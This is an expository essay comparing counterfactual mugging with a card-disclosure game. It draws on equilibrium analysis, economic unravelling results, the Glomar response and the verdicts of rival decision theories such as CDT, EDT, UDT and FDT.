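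The reader's thought experiment does show that Alice has no selfish reason to stay silent once she has seen the low card. But you also have no selfish reason to pay Omega after tails, and Nesov's stipulation that you will never see Omega again has the same effect as erasing Bob's memory. The objection is a reason to make the updateful choice in both problems, so it doesn't count against their equivalence.

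Repeated play would change the answer even for someone who reasons updatefully. Suppose that another round follows each one with probability *d*, and that once Alice has shown a low card, Bob expects her to show every low card from then on. Showing it saves her 25¢ today and costs her an average of 25¢ in each later round. She should therefore keep a low card hidden if she expects more than one later round on average, which means *d* is above 1/2. In a repeated counterfactual mugging, refusing saves you $100 today and costs you an average of $4,950 in each later game, so you should pay if *d* is above about 0.02. Because such a small chance is enough, Nesov has to rule out any further games with Omega to keep his problem hard.

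One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* wrote that paying is far less counterintuitive if the game is iterated. Another considered a version in which Omega asks you to murder 15 people, and felt substantially less uncomfortable after imagining a world full of people who face similar dilemmas. This suggested that part of what had felt like a purely ethical constraint was a social one. People who find it natural to pay Omega or to hide the low card may likewise be relying on habits suited to repeated dealings. If so, their intuitions are weak evidence about a game that happens once.

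Bob can also learn Alice's policy from her reputation. If she hides her card in the first round, he can usually tell which card it was once they settle their losses, because he loses *p*² on a low card and (1 − *p*)² on a high one. If it was low, he learns that she doesn't always show low cards. So he can update his picture of her, contrary to what the reader who would show the card in a unique game thought. Among people who always show low cards, hiding that first one may lose Alice most of a dollar, which she can recover only if she and Bob play again. In a single round she can't build a reputation, so Bob has to learn her policy some other way, most simply by watching her commit to it before she draws.

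## What happens if the card holder cannot commit to silence?

Suppose that Alice has no way to bind herself and that Bob knows this. She looks at her card and then does whatever costs her least. If she doesn't show it, Bob has to infer what her silence means from what someone in her position would choose. Under ordinary game theory, Alice shows every low card, Bob takes silence to mean a high one, and she expects to lose 50¢, twice what she would lose if she could commit to silence.

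### Solving the game

Game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In a game with hidden cards, Bob's beliefs must also fit the strategy Alice actually follows.

Let *p* now be the number Bob states when he sees no card. After Alice looks at her card, she compares two losses.

| Alice's card | Loss if she shows it | Loss if she hides it | What she prefers |
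|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | *p*² | To show it, if *p* is above 0 |
| High | $1 | *p*² | To hide it, if *p* is below 1 |

In an equilibrium, Bob cannot state 0 when he sees no card. If he did, Alice would hide every high card and lose nothing, so some hidden cards would be high and an honest Bob would have to state more than 0. Because he states more than 0, Alice shows every low card. Any card she hides must then be high, so Bob states 1 when he sees none. Alice loses nothing on a low card and a dollar on a high one.

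The other strategies all fail because Alice would want to depart from them after seeing one of her cards.

| Alice's strategy | Bob's number after silence | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never show | 1/2 | With a low card, she saves 25¢ by showing it |
| Show some low cards, hide every high one | Between 1/2 and 1 | With a low card, she always does better to show it |
| Show only high cards | 0 | With a high card, she saves $1 by hiding it |
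| Show some of each | Above 0, and below 1 if she ever hides a low card | She would rather show every low card |
| Show every low card | 1 | Nothing |

Randomising does not help Alice stay silent. She would be willing to toss a coin to decide whether to show a low card only if showing and hiding it cost her the same, which would require *p* to be 0.

The game has many equilibria, because Alice loses a dollar on a high card whether or not she shows it. In the equilibria where she always shows it, Alice is never silent, and she has no reason to change as long as Bob would state 1 if she were. All these equilibria cost her 50¢ on average, the most that any policy can cost her when Bob understands it.

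Alice also has more reason to show a low card the more Bob expects her to. If he thinks she never shows her card, showing a low one saves her 25¢. If he thinks she shows half of her low cards, he states 2/3 when she stays silent, and showing one saves her 44¢. If he expects to see every low card, showing one saves her a dollar.

These calculations describe what happens when Alice sees her card and then chooses the act that loses her the least. They don't settle whether she ought to choose as if she had committed to silence.

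### Why sellers tell buyers so much

Economists know this result from studying sellers who can prove how good their products are. Neither version of the card game refers to that research, but the same reasoning applies.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has data about his product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. He can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or the law forbids false advertising. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, then in equilibrium the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year in a paper on warranties and product quality.

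Economists call this process *unravelling*. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 3, so sellers of 4s and 5s would do better to prove their quality. The remaining unproven products would have an average quality of 2, so sellers of 3s would prove theirs too. The average would then fall to 1.5 and sellers of 2s would do the same. Only sellers of 1s would stay silent, so buyers would be right to pay 1 for any product without proof.

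Alice's deck has only two kinds of card, so her silence unravels in a single step. A low card is good news for her, like a product of quality 5 for its seller. A high card is like a product of quality 1, whose seller gets the same price whether or not he discloses the quality.

However, these sellers lose nothing on average from unravelling. They receive 3 if everyone is silent, and the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is also 3. Alice loses on average because her penalty is squared. If it were linear in Bob's number, she would still show her low cards, but she would have no reason to wish she could commit to silence.

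### What commitment changes

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) assume that the sender can commit, as Alice cannot, to not distorting or concealing what she learns. They contrast this with the models of Grossman and Milgrom, where the sender must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth. If Alice could commit before looking at her card, she would do best to reveal nothing, because her payoff is concave in Bob's belief. Since she chooses after looking, she reveals everything, even though the penalty is the same.

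Commitment does not always favour silence. Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. They agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. It points to guilt in

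0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of all cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

If the prosecutor cannot commit, but knows the truth in each case and can either prove it or keep quiet, he proves guilt whenever he can. The judge concludes that everyone else is innocent, so the prosecutor is back to convicting 30% of defendants. Both he and Alice lose by being unable to commit, though he would use commitment to mix good evidence with bad, and she would use it to stay silent.

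Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that the assumption is strong, but they give cases where it is roughly true. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy before it knows how its students will do. Major medical journals only consider trials that were registered before any patients enrolled, so researchers cannot easily redesign a trial after seeing the results. American law requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused.

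### Leaving the card face down

Alice may not need a contract or a law. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a sender who publicly chooses how much to find out, learns the result in private, and may then conceal it, although any message she sends must be verifiable. This game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the one with full commitment. The equivalence matters a good deal for Alice because it suggests that she should not look at her card. Kamenica (2019), in a review of the field, doubts that it matters much, since full commitment is closer to most of the real institutions that economists study.

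If Bob can see that she has left the card face down without looking at it, he learns nothing from her silence and states 1/2. She was tempted to show a low card only because she knew it was low. Without that knowledge, she prefers to leave the card face down. This costs her 25¢, while turning it over would cost her either nothing or a dollar, which averages 50¢.

Bob has to see that Alice hasn't looked at her card. If he takes her word for it and states 1/2, she can peek, show the card if it is low, and cut her average loss to 12.5¢. If Bob suspects this, he will go back to reading silence as a high card. Not looking is also no longer an option for Alice in Garrabrant's question, because she has already seen that her card is low.

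### How large a penalty would keep her silent?

If Alice must look at her card, she could sign a contract that fines her for showing it, as in Nesov's example of a contract that penalises people who refuse to pay Omega. In that example, any fine above $100 is enough.

The right fine for Alice is harder to find because the cost of hiding a low card depends on what Bob expects. Suppose the fine is 50¢ and Bob has read the contract. If he expects it to keep her silent, he states 1/2 after silence, so hiding a low card costs her 25¢ and showing it costs 50¢. She therefore hides it. If he expects her to show low cards anyway, he states 1 after silence, so hiding a low card costs her a dollar. She therefore shows it and pays the fine. Bob's expectation turns out to be correct in both cases.

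In the second case she loses 50¢ on a low card and a dollar on a high one, an average of 75¢, so she would have been better off without the contract. (In a third equilibrium, she shows about 59% of her low cards and loses 50¢ on average.)

A fine below 25¢ won't keep the card holder silent, because hiding a low card costs her at least 25¢ if Bob's beliefs about her are correct. A fine above a dollar always will, because silence can never cost her more than a dollar. She never has to pay this larger fine, so she loses less money on average than she would with a fine below 25¢. If the fine is between 25¢ and a dollar, whether the contract helps depends on whether Bob believes it will.

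### When Bob doesn't know whether she could have shown it

Unravelling also depends on Bob knowing that Alice was able to show her card. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates the general point with a seller who usually knows the quality of his good but occasionally gets inconclusive results. He tells buyers when he knows the quality is high and keeps quiet when he knows it is low. Buyers cannot distinguish a seller who is hiding low quality from one whose results were inconclusive, so they somewhat overestimate the quality of the low-quality good. In such games, the sender always withholds some information in equilibrium.

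A similar change to the card game would help Alice. Suppose that the cards come in a box whose lid jams with probability *t*. She can always see her card through a slot, but if the lid jams she cannot show it. Bob knows *t* and doesn't know whether the lid has jammed this time. Alice still shows every low card she can, so silence comes from a high card with probability 1/2 and from a stuck low card with probability *t*/2. Bob states

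*p* = (1/2) ÷ ((1 + *t*)/2) = 1/(1 + *t*),

and her expected loss is

(1 + *t*)/2 × 1/(1 + *t*)² = 1/(2(1 + *t*)).

A lid that jams one time in ten reduces Alice's average loss from 50¢ to about 45¢, and one that jams half the time reduces it to about 33¢. If the lid always jams, she loses 25¢, the same as if she had committed to silence. Before drawing, Alice would pay for a box that jams more often, but she would regret it whenever a low card got stuck inside.

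### Do people read silence this way?

People are less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information, and receivers then chose an action that mattered to the senders. The experimenters also asked the players about their beliefs, which let them check whether senders who kept quiet had a good reason to.

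Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the game did not unravel completely. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Withholding was a reasonable response because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, at least when receivers did not get repeated feedback.

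The example with five qualities shows how a little credulity can stop the unravelling. If buyers pay 2.5 for a product without proof, sellers of 1s and 2s both keep quiet. These unproven products have an average quality of only 1.5, but a seller of 2s has no reason to correct the buyers' mistake. A column on voluntary disclosure at the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". If unravelling were complete, buyers would not need this help, and a law forcing sellers to disclose would change little.

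In Alice's game, real players would differ from the theory mainly in the number Bob states, since Alice hides a high card either way. Suppose that she shows every low card and Bob, too trusting, states only 0.7 when he sees no card. She loses 49¢ on a high card and nothing on a low one, an average of 24.5¢. She would lose 25¢ by committing to silence, so she has nothing to gain from commitment against a Bob this trusting.

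In Garrabrant's game, Bob is very good at reasoning about Alice, so the experiment is not evidence against the 50¢ equilibrium there. But it is a reason to doubt that ordinary people would play that equilibrium, especially in a single round, where Bob cannot learn from his mistakes.

### The Glomar response

In the equilibrium without commitment, a player with a low card reveals it, so only a player with a high card stays silent. Bob would therefore be right to think that only someone with an important secret would "Glomarize", even though Garrabrant warned against this suspicion. Garrabrant's warning applies to people who refuse to answer as a policy and can be relied on to refuse even when the truth is harmless.

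The word "Glomar" comes from the name of a ship. A Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific in March 1968, and the CIA wanted to raise it without the Soviet Union finding out. According to OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the office that helps settle disputes over requests for US government records, the billionaire Howard Hughes announced that his company Global Marine would build a ship to collect minerals from the ocean floor. The ship was called the Hughes Glomar Explorer, with "Glomar" short for Global Marine, and it began the salvage in June 1974.

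The story reached the press in early 1975, followed by reports that the CIA had tried to keep it out. Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, requested the agency's records of these attempts under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA replied that the government's involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied" and that even the existence of such records was classified.

Phillippi sued, and in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976) the D.C. Circuit compared her to someone who has asked to see a document that says whether the CIA has the records. Bob is in a similar position when Alice will not turn over her card. The court reversed a lower court's ruling for the CIA and sent the case back, because the agency first had to explain in public, in as much detail as it could, why it was unable to answer. By then the government had already retreated from part of its original position,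 after disclosures it made in a tax case in Los Angeles.

The CIA did have a secret, so the original Glomar response looks like support for the suspicion that Garrabrant warns against. Refusals that hid nothing came later. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) advised agencies on what to do when someone asks whether a named person appears in law enforcement files, since being mentioned in such a file can damage a person's reputation. It says that agencies can protect the people in the files only if they refuse consistently, whether or not any records exist. If an agency answers "no records" to nine requests and refuses to confirm or deny on the tenth, it reveals that the tenth person is in its files.

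These numbers match the card game played with a deck in which one card in ten is high. If the agency refuses all ten requests, an outsider who knows the proportion gives each person a 10% chance of being in the files. If the agency tells nine of them that it has no records on them, the chance for the tenth rises to 100%. Refusing everyone protects the person in the files but leaves the other nine worse off than a plain "no records" would.

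Agencies can keep to a policy of silence more easily than Alice can. They answer many requests, so outsiders can learn their habits, and they have written rules that officials must follow even when an exception would do no harm. According to OGIS, the CIA's website lists ten subjects on which the agency will neither confirm nor deny having records. OGIS also says that agencies ordinarily give this answer without searching for the records, which is like leaving the card face down. The 1986 guidance did require a search in privacy cases, partly to check whether the person had died or the government had already acknowledged the investigation.

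One of the exceptions could cause unravelling again. The Department of Justice says an agency cannot refuse on privacy grounds if the person concerned has given the requester a written waiver. Someone who knows she has never been investigated could therefore sign a waiver for a prospective employer, who would receive a "no records" reply. If most applicants did the same, the employer would have reason to wonder about anyone who declined.

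## What do the rival decision theories recommend?

Alice shows every low card in the equilibrium without commitment because she looks first and then picks the act that loses her the least. Causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) recommend showing the low card and, by the same reasoning, keeping your $100 when Omega asks for it. Updateless and functional decision theory (UDT and FDT) recommend hiding the card and paying Omega. People have disagreed about what timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, recommends.

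### Why CDT and EDT both refuse

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write CDT and EDT in almost the same way. For an act *d* and an observation *o*, the agent works out an expected utility:

CDT: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), Obs = *o*]

EDT: E[*U* | *D* = *d*, Obs = *o*]

Both formulas take the observation as given and differ only in the "do". An agent who follows CDT imagines someone setting her act from outside, so only its effects change with it. An agent who follows EDT treats her act as further evidence, which can change her beliefs about anything correlated with it, including a prediction made yesterday.

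When Omega asks for the money, the agent has observed that the coin landed tails. Given that observation, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0 under both formulas, so both theories recommend refusing.

Refusing to pay is more surprising for EDT, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Paying Omega is also good evidence, in this case that Omega would have predicted your payment. But that prediction earns you money only if the coin lands heads, and you have already seen tails. The $10,000 therefore has a probability of 0 in EDT's expected value calculation, however sure you become that you would have received it on heads.

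EDT's recommendation therefore depends on when Omega asks. If Omega asked for your decision before showing you the coin, deciding to pay on tails would be evidence that you have an even chance of getting $10,000. EDT would recommend that decision for the same reason that it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

MacDermott and colleagues analyze a related case, the transparent Newcomb problem. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put in the million if and only if it expected the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. An agent who sees the million already knows the prediction, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Counterfactual mugging is slightly different because you never see Omega's prediction, so your choice may still be evidence about it. But after tails, the prediction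 can't affect your payoff.

In the card game, Alice's estimate of what silence costs can depend on which theory she follows. Suppose she has a low card and is fairly sure that Bob expects her to show it. If she follows CDT, she holds his opinion of her fixed, so she expects silence to cost her nearly a dollar. If she follows EDT, she treats hiding the card as evidence that she is someone who hides low cards. Bob knows what kind of player she is, so he would probably state a probability closer to 1/2, and silence would cost her closer to 25¢. Showing the card costs nothing, so she shows it under either theory.

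### Would a timeless agent pay?

Eliezer Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) to do better than both causal and evidential decision theory. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) extends the diagrams that causal decision theorists use by adding the results of computations, and it represents the decision-maker as one of these computations. If you and a predictor do the same calculation, supposing that yours has a different result means supposing that hers does too. An agent who follows TDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a similar agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

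*Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009) lists counterfactual mugging among the decision problems for which Yudkowsky had no general theory. In his version, the cost is $1,000 and the reward is $1,000,000. He was still sure that the agent should pay. An agent who expected to meet many such problems would rewrite herself to pay, so he called paying the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning the only one that would not make an agent want to change how she decides.

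Yudkowsky lacked a rule that produced this answer. By the time Omega asks, the agent already knows that she won't get the million. He wanted her to decide as if she didn't know how the coin had landed, and then to act on that decision even though she did. But he had no good formal way to make her choice in one state of knowledge depend on the choice she would make in another, using probabilities she had since replaced.

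Later accounts of TDT's verdict differ. An old LessWrong wiki entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes the answer as seemingly undefined. In the 2010 discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, someone who had read that TDT doesn't pay asked whether this was right. The reply was that TDT is underspecified, and that Nesov thought you could set it up by hand to pay, though others were sceptical.

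A participant in *Counterfactual Mugging: Alien Abduction Edition* explained how a timeless agent might be made to choose as an updateless one does. You can draw the agent's diagram so that it explicitly includes the heads world as something she still cares about. With the right diagram, she will make any choice that an updateless agent makes, but she doesn't naturally do so.

Refusing looks like the more natural verdict for TDT. If the agent first updates on tails and then asks what follows from each output of her calculation, she finds that paying loses $100, as it does under CDT. TDT lets Omega's prediction vary with her choice, but she has already ruled out heads, the only branch in which the prediction could earn her anything.

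### How UDT reaches the opposite verdict

Wei Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* partly because he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish TDT soon. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's program. The program receives an input containing everything the AI remembers and perceives, and must return an output. The world is another program, which runs the AI's program at certain points. For each possible output, the AI works out how the world would run if its program returned that output for that input. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

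Dai models counterfactual mugging in a few lines of code. The AI starts with $100. Under Nesov's labels for the coin, the tails part of the world runs the AI's program and subtracts $100 if the program decides to pay. The heads part runs Omega's prediction of the same program and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts payment. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI that pays ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while an AI that refuses has $100 either way. Paying therefore yields the usual $4,950 more on average.

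An ordinary Bayesian agent who learned "tails" would set the probability of heads to 0 before doing this sum, but Dai's agent never does. It may ignore parts of the world that its output cannot affect, since they add the same amount to every option. But the heads part contains a prediction of its output, so the agent keeps that part in the calculation with its original weight of one half.

An updateless agent still uses what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an AI has to state the probability that the next ball from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, drawn without replacement. After one red ball, the AI does best to state 4/9, as any Bayesian would. Its answer after a red first ball doesn't affect its score when the first ball is white, so it can fit each answer to the evidence. The two approaches recommend different actions only when what an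 agent does after one observation affects how well it does after another.

Dai's original agent chooses an output for the one input it has received. A later version, which he proposed as a correction, chooses a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for it:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

Here *f* is a policy, and the sum runs over every possible history *E* of the world. *U*(*E*) is the utility of that history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent gives it, supposing she follows *f*. She first finds the policy *f*\* with the highest expected utility, without using her input. Then she looks at the input *X* and does what *f*\* prescribes for it.

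For small problems, a simpler formalism will do. *Simple updateless decision theory* (SUDT) replaces programs and histories with a list of possible worlds *w*, each with a prior probability P(*w*). Every policy π leads to some outcome *o*(*w*, π) in each world, and the agent should follow the policy that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(*w*) × *U*(*o*(*w*, π)).

In Nesov's problem, the worlds are tails and heads, and the only decision is how to answer Omega's request. In the card game, the worlds are the low card and the high card, and Alice needs an instruction for each. Every world has a prior probability of one half, so the formula gives the ex ante averages, which are $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing in Nesov's problem, and −25¢ for never showing and −50¢ for each of Alice's other policies in the card game. UDT therefore recommends paying Omega and hiding the low card.

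The outcome in each world depends on the agent's whole policy, including instructions she never carries out in that world. The formula does not specify which world she is actually in, so it cannot express the objection that the coin landing tails should change the answer.

With Nesov's stakes and a perfect predictor, UDT recommends refusing to pay Omega if the coin's probability of heads is below 1/101. In the card-revealing game, however, the mix of cards doesn't change the recommendation. Alice does best never to show her card, as long as the deck contains both kinds and Bob knows the proportions.

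### Why Alice should compare whole policies

The card game also shows why Dai's move from single outputs to policies can matter. Suppose Alice has a low card and assumes she would have shown a high one. Bob will state 0 whether she shows the low card or hides it, because he will read her silence as a low card. He learns her card every time, so showing and hiding both have an expected loss of 50¢ before the draw. An agent who looks for the best output for a low card, holding everything else fixed, will find the two equally good.

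She finds another tie if she considers the high card while assuming that she would show a low one. She could therefore settle on showing every card, and no change to a single instruction would improve her average. Never showing would halve her loss, but to see this she has to change both instructions together. (If she thinks there is any chance at all that she would hide a high card, the first tie breaks in favour of hiding the low one.)

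Nesov's problem has only one instruction to choose, so the two versions of UDT agree about it.

### Where FDT fits

FDT, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, recommends paying for much the same reason as UDT. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give, an agent with beliefs *P*, a diagram *G* of what depends on what, and an observation *x* chooses the act *a* that maximises

E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)],

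where *V* is her utility. She imagines changing the result of her own decision procedure for the input *x*, and she lets everything that depends on that result change with it. Her observation never alters *P*. It only tells her which result to imagine changing.

In counterfactual mugging, the input *x* is Omega's request after the coin lands tails. Omega predicts what the same procedure returns for that input, so returning "pay" has an expected utility of $4,950 again, even though you already know the coin landed tails.

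For Alice, *x* is a low card. If she expects to hide high cards, then making the procedure return "hide" for a low one cuts her expected loss from 50¢ to 25¢. This formula chooses one act at a time, so the tie described above could arise too. Yudkowsky and Soares write in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, and that the choice between versions matters in certain dilemmas with several agents.

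MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a combination of updatelessness and a *logical* notion of dependence, on which changing your decision procedure also changes every other instance of it, wherever it is and whatever caused it. A theory can include either idea without the other, so they distinguish six theories. Their test cases are Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with identical source code. They don't discuss counterfactual mugging, so the last column of this table applies their definitions to it.

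| Theory | Updates before choosing? | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Omega's request after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| EDT | Yes | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | Yes | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless CDT | No | One box | Defect | Pay, if your policy causes Omega's prediction |
| Updateless EDT | No | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
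| FDT | No | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

An agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma has nothing to observe, so it makes no difference whether she updates. She cooperates if she thinks her twin's choice varies with hers. In the transparent Newcomb problem, by contrast, agents who update all take both boxes, whichever notion of dependence they use.

Updateful FDT is close to TDT, on the reading of TDT in which the agent refuses. MacDermott and colleagues don't make that comparison, and they know of no earlier updateful version of FDT.

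### The two things a payer needs

A theory recommends paying Omega or hiding a low card only if it has the agent choose before she updates and treat Omega's or Bob's belief as varying with her policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find the same two ideas behind UDT and call them *policy selection* and *logical counterfactuals*.

EDT and updateful FDT both recommend refusing to pay. They let Omega's prediction vary with the agent's choice, but the agent has already updated on the coin landing tails, so paying still loses $100.

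Someone might judge policies by the prior but think that Omega's prediction is fixed. She believes that Omega predicts payment with probability *m*, whatever policy she adopts. A policy of paying is then worth −$50 + $5,000*m* and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000*m*, so refusing is $50 better for every value of *m*.

Alice has the same problem if Bob will state some number *p* when she doesn't show her card, whatever her policy is. If she never shows her card, she loses *p*² every time. If she shows low cards, she loses *p*² only on high ones, or *p*²/2 on average. So even before she draws, she should plan to show low cards.

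| | Belief varies with the policy | Belief is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing before updating | Paying gains $4,950; hiding a low card saves 25¢ | Paying loses $50; hiding a low card costs *p*²/2 |
| Choosing after updating | Paying loses $100; hiding a low card costs 25¢ | Paying loses $100; hiding a low card costs *p*² |

Paying and hiding come out ahead only in the top left cell.

### When a commitment causes the belief

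Updateless CDT can end up in either cell of the top row. An agent who follows it uses her prior to choose a policy, but counts only what the policy physically causes. In MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the prediction, so adopting a different rule changes what the predictor does. Their updateless CDT agent therefore takes one box in the transparent Newcomb problem.

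Whether such an arrow belongs in the diagram depends on how the predictor gets his information. If Bob watches Alice sign a contract before she draws, her signature causes him to believe that she will stay silent. Updateless CDT then recommends never showing the card. But if Bob relies on a personality test that she took last year, no policy she adopts today can change the result, so updateless CDT recommends showing low cards. If Bob read the test correctly, he will state 1 when she is silent, and she will lose 50¢ on average.

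Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost him and a share-trading AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An AI that follows updateless CDT instead compares policies and sees that a policy of refusing would deter him, so it adopts that policy and never receives the demand.

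In a variant that changes only one detail, the researcher makes his prediction from a copy of the AI's original source code, which he obtained before the AI could modify itself. Nothing the AI does after that can causally affect his prediction. Updateless CDT now recommends paying. An AI that reasons causally and is sure of being blackmailed might even spend $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse, because it expects refusing to cost it an extra $50 million.

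Nesov's problem can be changed in the same way, because the agent hears of the game too late for Omega to observe her adopting a policy. If Omega's prediction rests on what she was like last year, a causal agent who chooses a policy today calculates that paying has an expected loss of $50, and refuses. She calculates an expected gain of $4,950 only if she treats her policy as already in place when Omega assessed her. UDT and FDT avoid this difficulty because they require only a logical connection between her decision and Omega's prediction.

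### Can we say exactly what depends on what?

Nobody has a full account of logical dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues point out that you could test the causal effects of policies by assigning them to people at random and seeing how they fare, but there is no comparable way to find out what would follow if a decision procedure returned a different answer. Dai's post leaves the problem to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he does not specify.

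Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that attempts to do better by using formal proof. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one searches for a policy that it can prove would lead to that outcome. If we describe counterfactual mugging by its average payoffs, the best outcome is $4,950, and there is a proof that paying leads to it.

Logical implication causes a problem here because a false statement implies everything. If a simple program always pays, one can prove that it doesn't refuse, and it follows logically that *if* it refuses, the outcome is $4,950. An algorithm that happens to check refusing first will then recommend refusing. Soares and Fallenstein report that this cannot happen when the algorithm evaluates its own choice, but they still doubt that logical implication is the right way to define "what would happen if".

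Anyone who only wants to know what to say to Omega can avoid these difficulties by using updateless EDT. It judges a policy by how well people who have it do on average, which requires no theory of logical causes, and people who pay do better on average. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

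### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

The closest relative of UDT in academic philosophy is Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, from his paper *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), where "binding" means precommitment. Soares and Fallenstein describe his procedure as similar to Dai's. MacDermott and colleagues list it among proposals that formalise acting as you would ideally have precommitted to act, even if you never had the chance. Meacham's agent does this by choosing the best policy instead of the best act.

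An agent of this kind pays Omega and hides the low card if she treats the other party's belief as varying with her policy. MacDermott and colleagues group Meacham's theory with FDT, as theories in which the agent intervenes on her policy instead of treating it as evidence. If that intervention is causal in the ordinary sense, Meacham's theory has the same limits as updateless CDT, so a Bob who relies on last year's personality test would be a problem for it.

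Meacham also has to deal with policies that make accurate prediction impossible. In some versions of the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor fills the second box if and only if she expects the agent to take one box, whatever the agent sees. An agent could resolve to take one box when the second box is empty and both when it is full. Any prediction would then be wrong, although the predictor is supposed to be reliable. MacDermott and colleagues report that Meacham stipulates that agents may not follow such policies, but they prefer to have the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

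Neither remedy is needed for Omega or Bob. Omega predicts only your response to tails, and it doesn't show you a prediction that you could try to falsify. Bob states a probability about Alice's card after she has acted, so he doesn't announce what she will do either. Even if she knew in advance what he would say, she could not change the card she had drawn.

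## What are the arguments for paying?

UDT and FDT recommend paying Omega, but someone who has just heard that the coin landed tails can ask why she should follow either theory. She can accept that payers do $4,950 better on average and still object that the average includes $10,000 from a branch she knows did not happen. To persuade her, a defender of paying has to explain why that branch should still count, or why she should doubt that the coin landed tails.

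### Choosing how to choose

CDT and EDT recommend refusing to pay Omega after the coin lands tails, but before the toss both favor being an agent who would pay. An agent who follows either theory and can change how she makes decisions therefore has a reason, by that theory's own standards, to stop following it. Defenders of paying add the premise that a good theory of choice should not give its followers a reason to abandon it. This requirement is called reflective consistency, and only theories that recommend paying meet it here.

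An everyday case makes the premise plausible. If you set out for a shop and then learn that it is closed, you go home, and there was nothing wrong with your plan. But it would be odd to plan to go *even if the shop is closed* and then go home on learning that it is. An agent who follows CDT does the same with Omega. She plans to pay if the coin lands tails, then refuses when it does, although she has learned nothing that her plan didn't allow for.

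Some people care about this because of its implications for AI. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* (UDT), an AI whose choices depart from its plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is inherently risky. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent would survive its self-modification, and sketches some basic results for several versions of UDT.

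The usual reply is that all this supports committing to pay beforehand. According to the wiki's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging*, people generally agree about that and disagree only about what to do if you didn't commit. Someone who never made that commitment has nothing to gain by paying after tails. In Newcomb's problem, if you act as though you had committed yourself to one box, you will probably find the million in it, but in counterfactual mugging, acting after tails as though you had committed to paying loses you $100.

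*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post that treats commitment as separate from rational choice, proposes making a single commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. This covers games you have never heard of, so it would apply even though Nesov's game is revealed too late for you to commit to paying in that game specifically. But it does not help someone who meets Omega before making the commitment.

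It may also come too late for a causal agent if Omega bases its prediction on what she was like last year. The post argues, probably correctly outside the thought experiment, that this hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has been predicting us accurately enough to tell the difference.

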